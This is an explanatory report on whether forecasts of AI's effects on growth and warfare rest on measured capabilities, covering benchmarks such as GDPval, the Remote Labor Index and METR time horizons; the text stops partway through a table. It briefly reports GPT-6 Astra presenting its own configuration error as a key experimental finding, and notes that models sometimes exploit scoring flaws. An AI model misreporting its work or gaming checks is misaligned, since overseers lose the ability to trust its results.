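# Whether forecasts of AI's economic and military effects rest on what AI can do now

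## What the forecasts claim and what it means for one to be grounded

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, economists, banks, research groups and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have published forecasts of how AI will affect economic growth. These forecasts vary widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 30 percent for how much AI might add to yearly growth over the next decade. Some forecasters also expect the country that leads in AI to gain a decisive military advantage.

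AI has changed a lot while people have been making these forecasts, and it is still changing. A forecaster can work from existing AI, a projection of how it will improve, or a hypothetical future system. Readers cannot tell from the final percentage alone which of these the forecaster used.

### What the numbers measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage change, adjusted for inflation. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, reproduces a graph in which US income per person has stayed close to a trend line of 2 percent annual growth since 1870, apart from the Great Depression and the rebound after it. Forecasters who leave AI aside expect little change. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey study, reports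 a typical baseline for total US growth of 2.0 percent a year in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run, so one extra percentage point would be a large increase.

An economy can grow because more people work, because they have more equipment, or because the same people and equipment yield more. Labor productivity is output per hour of work, and it rises with better equipment or better methods. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labor and capital, and its growth is the part of economic growth that adding workers or machines does not explain. A technology that raises TFP usually raises labor productivity by more, because higher returns attract investment, which gives each worker more capital.

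In this field, capability means what an AI model can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A model that can draft sound contracts has that capability even if no law firm has bought it, but it does not affect GDP until firms use it. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters often express this as growth several times faster than today's. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving sets a stricter threshold in its report, which reserves the term "explosive growth" for growth of 30 percent a year in gross world product. At that rate, world output would double every two to three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years at present.

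### The range of forecasts

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) collected fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. The lowest is from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, who expects AI to raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Ten of the fourteen, including Acemoglu's, are between 0.07 and 1.5 points a year. Among these, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast 0.2 for Europe, the Penn Wharton Budget Model 0.15 for the United States, and the bank Goldman Sachs 1.5. Two more forecasts are 2.5 and 2.8. The two highest are 18 percent, from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 percent, from GATE, a simulation built by the research group Epoch AI.

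Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could raise economic growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more within the decade. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite both claims in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they decline to call it a forecast.

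These figures measure different things. Acemoglu's is TFP, Goldman's is US labor productivity, and Epoch's is gross world product. Economists at the OECD, the organization of mostly rich countries, gave one estimate for the United States as both 0.25 to 0.6 points a year of TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 points of labor productivity. Those ranges differ by a factor of roughly 1.5 because the measures differ, not because the assumptions about AI do. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also use 1.5 as the long-run multiplier to convert TFP gains into labor productivity gains. In Cunningham's list, the column is for growth above the normal rate, but the 18 and 30 percent are total growth rates.

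The forecasts also cover different periods. Goldman's ten years begin only after businesses have widely adopted AI, while Acemoglu's begin immediately. Goldman's analysts observed that past productivity booms started about 20 years after the breakthrough behind them. AI Frontiers mixes periods when it reports a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's 0.71 percent, which covers ten years, and Korinek's 18 percent, which covers one. On a yearly basis the ratio is about 250, though this still compares TFP with GDP.

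The low estimates are also less independent than they appear. The IMF's economists used Acemoglu's framework with nearly identical inputs, and the Penn Wharton modelers used one of the same inputs, the share of suitable tasks that firms can profitably automate. Among the higher estimates, the Bank for International Settlements assumed a productivity gain of 1.5 points a year because Goldman and others had already estimated a gain of about that size, and its figure of 2.5 is the effect on GDP under that assumption. If the shared inputs are wrong, several of these forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

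### Levels and rates

Small differences in yearly growth rates lead to large differences in wealth, and most people have a poor sense of how large. Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working back to the rate. If an economy grows to *M* times its size in *T* years, its yearly growth rate *g* satisfies (1 + *g*)^*T* = *M*, so *g* = *M*^(1/*T*) − 1. Doubling in 15 years gives 2^(1/15) ≈ 1.047, or 4.7 percent a year. A tenfold rise gives 10^(1/15) ≈ 1.166, or 16.6 percent. The same formula can be used to calculate how much an economy would grow if a forecast's yearly rate lasted.

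| Yearly growth | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 times | 1.8 times | 35 |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times | 15 |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times | 7.3 |
| 15% | 8.1 times | 66 times | 5.0 |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times | 4.5 |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,620 times | 2.6 |

If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five of the 15 years, doubling by the end requires an average of about 6.1 percent over the remaining ten. The table is also useful for interpreting less precise claims. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. But the words they quote don't include an interval, and doubling every five years would require growth of only 15 percent a year, which is still far outside the American record since 1870.

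Forecasts also differ in whether AI raises the level of output once or lastingly raises its growth rate as well. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of a one-time rise: productivity grew faster while light bulbs spread, and once everyone had them, output per hour stayed permanently higher but its growth rate fell back. Acemoglu's 0.71 percent is also a one-time rise, and the yearly figure spreads it over a decade. Other forecasters add a lasting increase in the growth rate because they expect AI to speed up research too. In 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work accounts for 60 percent of the economy's value, which yields a one-time gain of 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent. They then added one percentage point of growth a year for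 faster research. With baseline growth of 1.5 percent a year, output after 20 years is about 59 percent higher with the one-time gain alone and nearly doubles with the extra point, so a good part of the result comes from the assumption about research.

### Three ways to choose the AI

In a commentary, Acemoglu (2024) described Goldman's forecast and a similar one from the consultancy McKinsey as "at least more grounded" than visions of machines that do everything. Here, a forecast is grounded if its inputs come from measurements of existing AI systems, or from projecting such measurements by a stated rule. A grounded forecast can still be wrong, because the definition covers only where its inputs come from.

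Many academic forecasts hold present AI fixed. They start with measurements of what current systems can do and how much they save, then estimate what happens as more firms use them. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, criticizes most academic forecasts for this, and says that both Acemoglu and the pair Aghion and Bunel effectively assume that AI will get no better. Acemoglu argues that nobody can say much about AI in 20 or 30 years, but that most effects within ten must come from existing technologies "and improvements to them". That is sensible for a ten-year horizon, since firms take years to absorb a new tool, but it leaves open how large the improvements will be. The two shares of tasks in Acemoglu's calculation come from studies of 2023 and 2024, and if Cunningham is right, nothing in the calculation raises them as models improve. By September 2026 Moll and Imas,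 who are skeptical of double-digit growth, had written that the explosion in capabilities which technologists had predicted was already happening. A forecast based on the models of 2023 is therefore grounded in what AI could do then, but may be badly out of date.

Other forecasters take a series of past measurements and extend it by a rule. One such series is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Cunningham thinks it is probably the best concrete metric available. A forecaster can use it to ask what would follow once AI can do a task that takes a person a month. Forecasts of this type are grounded as long as the rule is explicit, but the trend may change, or the quantity with the neat trend may be a poor guide to the work that matters.

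In a scenario, the author assumes a future AI and derives its effects. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent growth rate, for example, comes from a simulation that assumes machines take over all work within 20 years.

Most forecasts combine measurements with assumptions, so it is better to ask which inputs are based on measurements than to call a whole forecast grounded or ungrounded. Goldman's analysts assumed, without testing AI on the tasks in their occupational database, that it could manage work up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. The Penn Wharton modelers used a calculation similar to Acemoglu's but made a modest allowance for progress by letting the saving in labor costs grow from about 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. Epoch's GATE uses measured trends in how much computing AI needs, but the amount needed to automate a whole economy has to be assumed because nobody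 has observed it.

### What follows from an assumed AI

The clearest recent scenarios come from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper of the Anthropic Institute. Their model assumes a path of AI capabilities and calculates the resulting paths for GDP, wages and unemployment. They ran it on three capability paths, called modest, substantial and extreme. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year.

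*How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts US GDP at about $31.0 trillion in January 2026. By January 2030, it is $33.6 trillion without AI, $34.1 trillion on the modest path, $36.3 trillion on the substantial path and $44.4 trillion on the extreme path. GDP on the extreme path is then 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. Growth on that path averages about 9.4 percent a year over the four years and reaches 15 percent at the end.

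If the economics in this model is right, growth will reach 15 percent provided that AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Someone who expects AI to do only a twentieth of that work can accept every equation and still expect far lower growth, because the derivation contains no evidence about how much work AI will do. A forecast also requires a probability that AI will do almost half. Someone who puts that probability at one in twenty gets a one-in-twenty chance of 15 percent growth by this route. Showing that present AI models cannot do half of cognitive work would not refute the economic model, because it does not assume that they can.

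Moll and Imas take a similar view of growth theory in general. They show that a textbook model produces explosive growth once machines can replace workers throughout the economy, but they have doubts about the five assumptions that they think must all hold for this to happen in practice.

People who build such models often distinguish the results from their own predictions. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has said that 30 percent average growth in the United States over ten years is not a personal prediction, and Epoch AI has written that its researchers were surprised at how quickly explosive growth arises in the simulation. Yet the 30 percent appears in lists of forecasts beside Acemoglu's 0.07. News reports omit the assumptions behind a result even more easily. Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026) described one of Anthropic's internal economic models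 as "forecasting" its result, under a headline about a vast boost to US GDP. If that model works as Korinek and colleagues' does, its result is not a forecast until someone justifies the assumptions about AI that went into it. Amodei's growth figures can also be conditional. According to saanyaojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, an essay by Amodei treats sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year as plausible once AI meaningfully speeds up science. That leaves open whether and when AI will do so, which is most of what the reader wants to know.

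### From a capable model to national output

Several steps separate an AI's test score from its effect on GDP. Cunningham arranges the available data on AI's impact as a waterfall, with capabilities at the top, followed by the uplift in people's productivity, adoption, what people use AI for, and finally economic effects such as changes in hiring and wages. To predict economic effects from capabilities, a forecaster must supply a number or an assumption at each stage.

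The first quantity is how much real work current models do well. If the forecast looks years ahead, the forecaster also has to project that capability forward and say why the trend should continue. The next is the gain per task, meaning the time or money a worker saves on one instance of a task after checking and correcting the AI's output. That gain counts only where people use AI, so the forecaster also needs a diffusion share, which is the fraction of suitable instances in which they do. The forecaster then has to add up the savings on separate tasks to get a change in national output. That change depends on bottlenecks, which are steps that AI does not speed up and that therefore limit the whole process. Several of these quantities are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. A forecaster who is 50% too high at each of three steps ends up with more than three times the true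 value.

Forecasters disagree about different questions. According to AI Frontiers, Acemoglu and Korinek disagree about capability. Acemoglu expects AI to remain weak at work that depends on context and has no clear measure of success, while Korinek expects it to handle steadily harder tasks. Goldman and the OECD disagree mainly about how quickly firms will adopt AI and regulators will allow it. Forecasters also disagree about whether AI can automate research itself, which determines whether the gains come once or keep compounding. Evidence that settles one of these questions may not settle the others.

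Forecasts of military effects need a similar chain. A model does well in a test; an armed force builds it into a weapon, a command system or a tool for breaking into networks; the system then changes what that force can do in the field. A forecast of military dominance must also predict what the opponent's AI will be able to do, because a better drone is worth less against an enemy who has the same one. A growth forecast can do without this, since a country can grow richer while its rivals grow richer too. Cunningham lists hacking, ransomware and drone warfare among the cases in which AI could plainly help both sides and nobody knows which side will benefit more. The closest Cunningham could find to a general theory is a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, whose simple models of invasions and cyberattacks favor the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

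## How well current models do real work

A forecast based on existing AI needs an estimate of how much paid work that AI can do. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of problems researchers use to compare models, are a poor source for this estimate. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that benchmark makers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and set the difficulty by what earlier models could do instead of what people can do. AI companies also sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks.

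Since 2025, several groups have tested models on paid work, and the results depend heavily on the test. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71 percent of the tasks in a test called GDPval. The same model successfully completed 2.5 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI), according to figures in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In early 2026, a forecaster could have cited either number as the share of work AI can do, although they differ by a factor of about 28.

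### Four tests of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, chosen from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and each takes a professional about seven hours. In one task the model plays an account manager at a medical equipment maker and has to quote a price to a possible client, using a spreadsheet of prices and some World Health Organization standards that it must find online. Experts then compare the model's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call a tie. The usual score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins or ties. In February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest score, 74 percent, with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so current models would probably score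 well above that.

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests AI models on work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals wrote its 480 tasks, which take an expert about two hours each. The model gets a file system that holds far more than it needs. For example, it may have to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European privacy law, using a folder that also contains another client's files and other countries' privacy laws. A second AI model checks the answer against a rubric, a list of points that good work must satisfy. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the top score in February 2026, at 30 percent. The developers also used AI models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how different this made the tasks from ordinary office work.

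The RLI comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Most of its projects are jobs that freelancers had already done for money. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After filtering and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240, each with a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects had taken the professionals an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5), and the average price was $633 (median $200).

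Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project, but work could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

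The Epoch Automation Reports test AI models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI's own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and experiment design. Each model had roughly the information a new hire would get, plus a workspace and a Google account. It got one attempt per task, with no human help. The score is the share of rubric items the work satisfied, judged by the standards Epoch applies to its employees.

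| Test | Source of the tasks | Average human time | Who judges | Top score and its date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts, who compare it with a professional's work | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | 2 hours | An AI model with a rubric | 30% (Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| RLI | Mostly past freelance jobs | 29 hours | Human evaluators, who compare it with a professional's work | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |
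| Epoch Automation Reports | Regular work at Epoch AI | – | Epoch, by its standards for staff | 65% (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |

The percentages in the last column measure different things. The RLI's 15.8 percent is the share of whole projects that passed, while Epoch's 65 percent is the share of items passed within tasks. None of the tasks behind Epoch's figure passed as a whole, so Epoch's score would be zero under the RLI's rule.

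### How much of the RLI's rise comes from better models

When the RLI came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 percent, and the worst, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.8 percent (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent. Allowing for sampling error with 240 projects, the true rate is about 1 to 5 percent for Manus and about 11 to 20 percent for Fable 5, so luck does not explain the rise.

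Early accounts of the July result, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and the newsletter Import AI (2026), gave 16.1 percent. That figure seems to cover only the 218 of 240 projects that Fable 5 had completed. Thirty-five successes out of 218 is 16.1 percent, while no whole number of successes out of 240 gives that figure, and 38 out of 240 is 15.8 percent. The difference hardly matters, because Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6 percent if it had failed all 22 remaining projects.

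The testing conditions changed much more. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and a computer that lacked much of the software they needed. By July the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and had installed more than 30 professional programs. It ran the models in Claude Code and Codex, the tools programmers use with them every day. It also added a separate critic agent, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the finished files, checks them against the brief as a demanding client would, and sends the work back until it passes or the budget runs out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose developer charges more for the same amount of text.

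The older models' scores come from older setups, so nobody can say exactly how much of the rise came from better models and how much from better setups. The Center and Scale AI had already extended the time limit and installed more software before they tested Opus 4.5, and it scored only about 4 percent, so those two changes did little for the models of the time. In July, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent, both in Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but the Center set both budgets so that most projects would finish within them. Most of the 7.5-point difference is probably due to the model.

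The other 5.8 points, from 2.5 to 8.3, came when models and conditions improved together. Even if better conditions account for all of that increase, the last 7.5 points are more than half of the total rise of 13.3. The critic may also help a strong model more than a weak one, in which case some of those 7.5 points depend on it too. The Center found that the critic improved results, but has put off a careful study of spending.

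It is fair to give agents a critic and a decent budget, since a firm that wanted usable work would pay for both. But these additions make the trend look steeper than it was. The one-hour limit probably kept the first agents from doing as well as they could have, and a line from 2.5 to 15.8 percent makes the effect of that limit look like slow progress followed by fast progress.

If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on all 240 projects, each of the 38 acceptable results would have cost about $950, compared with the $633 that professionals charged on average. The real cost was lower because most projects should have finished under the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the acceptable results.

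### Human and AI judges

Evaluating this work by hand takes time, so the Center built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center tuned the judge on four earlier agents, which human evaluators had passed on 3.3 percent of projects overall, and then tested it on two newer models. The judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 percent of projects and Opus 4.8 on 18.8 percent, while human evaluators had passed them on 6.25 and 8.33 percent, respectively. Its pass rates were 2.9 and 2.3 times the human rates, though it still ranked the models about right.

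In one project, for example, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude model without textures and supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of one made from the model. A judge can detect this only by opening the 3D file in the right program and looking at the geometry. Today's agents are still weak at operating such programs, which is why the AI worker makes these errors and the AI judge misses them.

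The judge's scores were accurate for the old models but far too high for the new ones. This should worry forecasters, because a trend built on those scores would have shown much faster progress than clients would have noticed. The risk is smaller in APEX-Agents, where the AI judge checks for particular facts and about 90 percent of the answers are text. GDPval's developers also tried an automated grader, and they report that it agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

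The human evaluators agreed more than 94 percent of the time, Mazeika and colleagues report, but that is weak evidence of reliable grading when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree about 95 percent of the time. Outsiders can't check much either, because the developers keep 230 of the 240 projects private so that AI companies cannot train on them. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, an entry in its benchmark directory, lists the review verdict as "Not enough info".

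### Why 65 percent is a failed task

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the February 2026 trial that led to the Epoch Automation Reports. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had the best agents of the time attempt parts of his job. They failed every task, though Ho predicted that this would change before the end of the decade. In October, on a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65 percent of the rubric items.

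Hong and colleagues still count this work as a failure. Epoch would have rejected any of it or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. Meeting about two-thirds of the items also doesn't mean that AI is two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because those items may be the easy ones. For example, the models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

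The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their text limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart with too much information. An Epoch designer with the same assignment made a clean, simple one.

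Epoch removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable one in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch removes each task once AI can do it, the 65 percent average will cover only the work that AI still gets wrong, and it could stay at that level for years while AI takes over more of the job. The list of removed tasks may become the better measure of how much of the job AI can do.

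*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November tests of six models, including the two new ones in its title. None of the six met the standard for an employee, although those two lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

A model can meet most of the requirements of its tasks and still complete almost no tasks. If a task has ten requirements and the model meets each one with probability *p*, independently of the rest, it meets all ten with probability *p*^10.

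| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On these assumptions, when a model's success rate per item rises from 65 to 90 percent, the share of work it finishes rises from almost none to about a third. At 99 percent per item, it finishes about nine-tenths. Scores on a test that counts only finished work can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Real requirements differ in difficulty, however, and if a model always fails one of the ten, its pass rate stays at zero no matter how well it does on the other nine.

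Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional tasks, reports one score that includes partial credit and another that counts only complete passes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on both, with 77.4 percent and 45.9 percent. The ranking can depend on which score is used. GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 with partial credit, 73.1 percent to 71.6, but completely passes slightly fewer tasks, 42.6 percent to 43.4.

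### Why one model scores 71 percent and 2.5 percent

The length of the work seems to explain GPT-5.2's gap between GDPval and the RLI better than the tests' acceptance rules do. An average RLI project takes a person about four times as long as a GDPval task, and Brand and Burnham gave this as one reason for the RLI's low scores in February. The acceptance rules explain little of the gap because, in both tests, people judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's.

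In the Center's July results, the models' success rate on RLI projects does not fall as human working time rises, and if anything it rises slightly. Transcribing music can be quick for a skilled professional even when every model fails at it, while a model can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours. Time horizons, which rate models by how long the tasks they can complete take people, therefore fit the RLI badly.

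The kind of output seems to matter more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, for which models produce text or office documents. A typical RLI project is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, or to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a given list of instruments. AI models are generally weaker with images and sound than with text. The RLI's selection rules favored such work, because evaluators had to be able to judge each result by eye or ear in a web viewer. Mazeika and colleagues therefore excluded back-end programming, which runs on a server and at which models might have done well. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, so 15.8 percent is not the share of all remote work that AI can do.

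File formats were also an obstacle, because designers use programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360, which do not run on the agents' Linux computers. The agents had to use less capable substitutes. In another early setup, they passed video work to Google's video generator, Veo 3, which often garbled written text, so the RLI score included Veo's mistakes as well as the agents'.

The benchmarks also differ in what they give the model. GDPval and the RLI supply what it needs and little else, while in APEX-Agents it must first find the relevant files among unfinished projects and duplicates. This may partly explain why the best model scored only 30 percent on two-hour tasks in APEX-Agents, while another scored 74 percent on seven-hour tasks in GDPval. The developers' efforts to make the APEX tasks hard must also have contributed.

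The choice of occupations to test also matters, and it is disputed. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam are wrong to choose fields by their share of GDP or from a standard list of occupations, because AI's effects are very uneven and many tasks do not justify the price of the best models. GDPx has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra led it in November 2026. This selection makes sense for comparing the most advanced models, but it would mislead in a forecast of national output, because government and real estate are part of GDP whether or not AI is useful there.

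### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

All four tests score one finished piece of work per task, so they don't show whether the AI would succeed again tomorrow or with a slightly different request. A firm needs to know that if it wants to stop checking the AI's work.

Even when a model rarely fails, its chance of succeeding on every one of several tries can be much lower than its chance on a single try. Suppose a model succeeds on 97 percent of its tries at a task, and its errors are independent. The chance that it succeeds five times in a row is 0.97^5, or about 86 percent, so the risk of at least one failure is 14 percent, compared with 3 percent on a single try. Over twenty tries, the chance of no failures falls to 54 percent.

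The economist Joshua Gans has argued that a single benchmark score misstates what a model is worth in deployment, because the score is an average over many tasks and a user needs to know how reliable the model is on one particular task. For example, Fable 5's 38 successes on the RLI, a score of 15.8 percent, could be 38 projects that it would complete every time, or they could come from 76 that it completes half the time. In the first case, clients who can recognize that type of project in advance can hand those projects over and stop checking the results, but in the second, someone has to inspect every result, and the savings may disappear.

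### Tidy tasks, poor tools and human help

A common objection is that these tests make AI look more useful than it is because the tasks are too tidy. Brand and Burnham stress that in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the RLI, the model receives one fixed set of instructions and hands in one result. People at work ask what the client wants, show a draft and change course. The RLI's developers removed projects that required talking to anyone. The tests also leave out a company's policies and strategy, and their developers strip out confidential data, which may simplify the material. In about 5 percent of GDPval tasks, the model can now look up how things turned out. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as though that period were still to come. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not show that AI can take over whole jobs.

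More recent tests are messier. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes one with 56 simulated companies, each with a nine-hour workday, 15 simulated colleagues, nine workplace systems and a handbook of 29 documents. New tasks can arrive during the day. An agent passes a workday only if it completes all its duties and does nothing the rules forbid. Thirteen of 18 models passed less than 20 percent of the workdays, which supports the objection for most models. But Fable 5.2 passed 69.6 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4 percent, so the best models can cope with a good deal of mess.

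ORGWorld uses software to check that the agent did its duties and broke no rules, but a manager might still have found the work mediocre. Fable 5.2 passed most of these workdays but fell short at Epoch, where quality counted. For the strongest models, poor judgment and lack of polish may therefore now be larger obstacles than interruptions and cluttered folders, though simulated colleagues are probably easier to deal with than real ones.

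Other people think the tests understate how useful AI is, partly because of the tools they provide. The RLI's one-hour limit is the clearest case. Brand and Burnham suspect a similar problem in APEX-Agents, where the model has to manage 79 special-purpose tools. Many of these repackage ordinary programming tools that the model could probably use better directly. Models are also getting better at operating software. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. Since weak computer use held agents back on the RLI in July, newer models would probably score higher there.

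Some experienced users already rate the newest models close to experts. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with gaps that are no longer due to simple errors. Mollick asked it for the most impressive thing it could make for the blog's readers, and judged the resulting video to be near the level of a human expert. Because the model could choose what to make, it could avoid whatever it does badly. The RLI project to redraw an existing ring with a different stone allowed no such choice, and Fable 5's version had prongs that no professional would have delivered.

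People also correct AI's work in practice, and the four tests do not allow for this. The RLI gives the same zero to a floor plan that needs ten minutes of fixing and to one that an architect would have to redo from scratch. Its automation rate measures how often AI can replace a freelancer outright, but AI can help a freelancer long before it can replace one. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such tests to change office work as coding agents have changed programming, with people doing less of the work themselves and spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

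How much a model's work helps depends on how long it takes to find and fix the mistakes. Anyone at Epoch could see at a glance that Fable 5.1's chart was cluttered. The error in GPT-6 Astra's experiment was harder to catch because the model had written it up as a result, and a colleague would have had to investigate the failed runs to find the cause. Both pieces of work might have met the same share of rubric items yet taken very different amounts of time to fix. To learn how much time AI saves, researchers have to time people doing the same work with and without it.

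## Extrapolating capability growth and testing the trend

Tests of paid work show what models can do on one date. A long-range forecast also needs a rate of improvement, which most benchmarks cannot measure for long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The best model scored 43.9 percent in 2020. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent, and they have little room to improve because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors.

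Many forecasters therefore use a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, introduced the measure. Time horizons have no maximum, so the same chart can show GPT-2, from 2019, at about two seconds and a 2026 model at many hours.

### How METR measures a time horizon

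METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the time people need for each task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. The tasks range from questions about programming syntax, which take people a few seconds, to fixing the control software of a wheeled robot, which takes them about 30 hours.

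METR then runs the model six times on each task, and software scores the results. Staff look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and correct those scores. Next, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the term in the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes that term as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

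The last step is to plot log₂ *h* for the leading models against their release dates and fit a straight line. If the line rises by one unit every *D* days, the horizon doubles every *D* days.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though readers often misread it as how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so the model doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

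### How fast the horizon has grown

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated the doubling time over three periods.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
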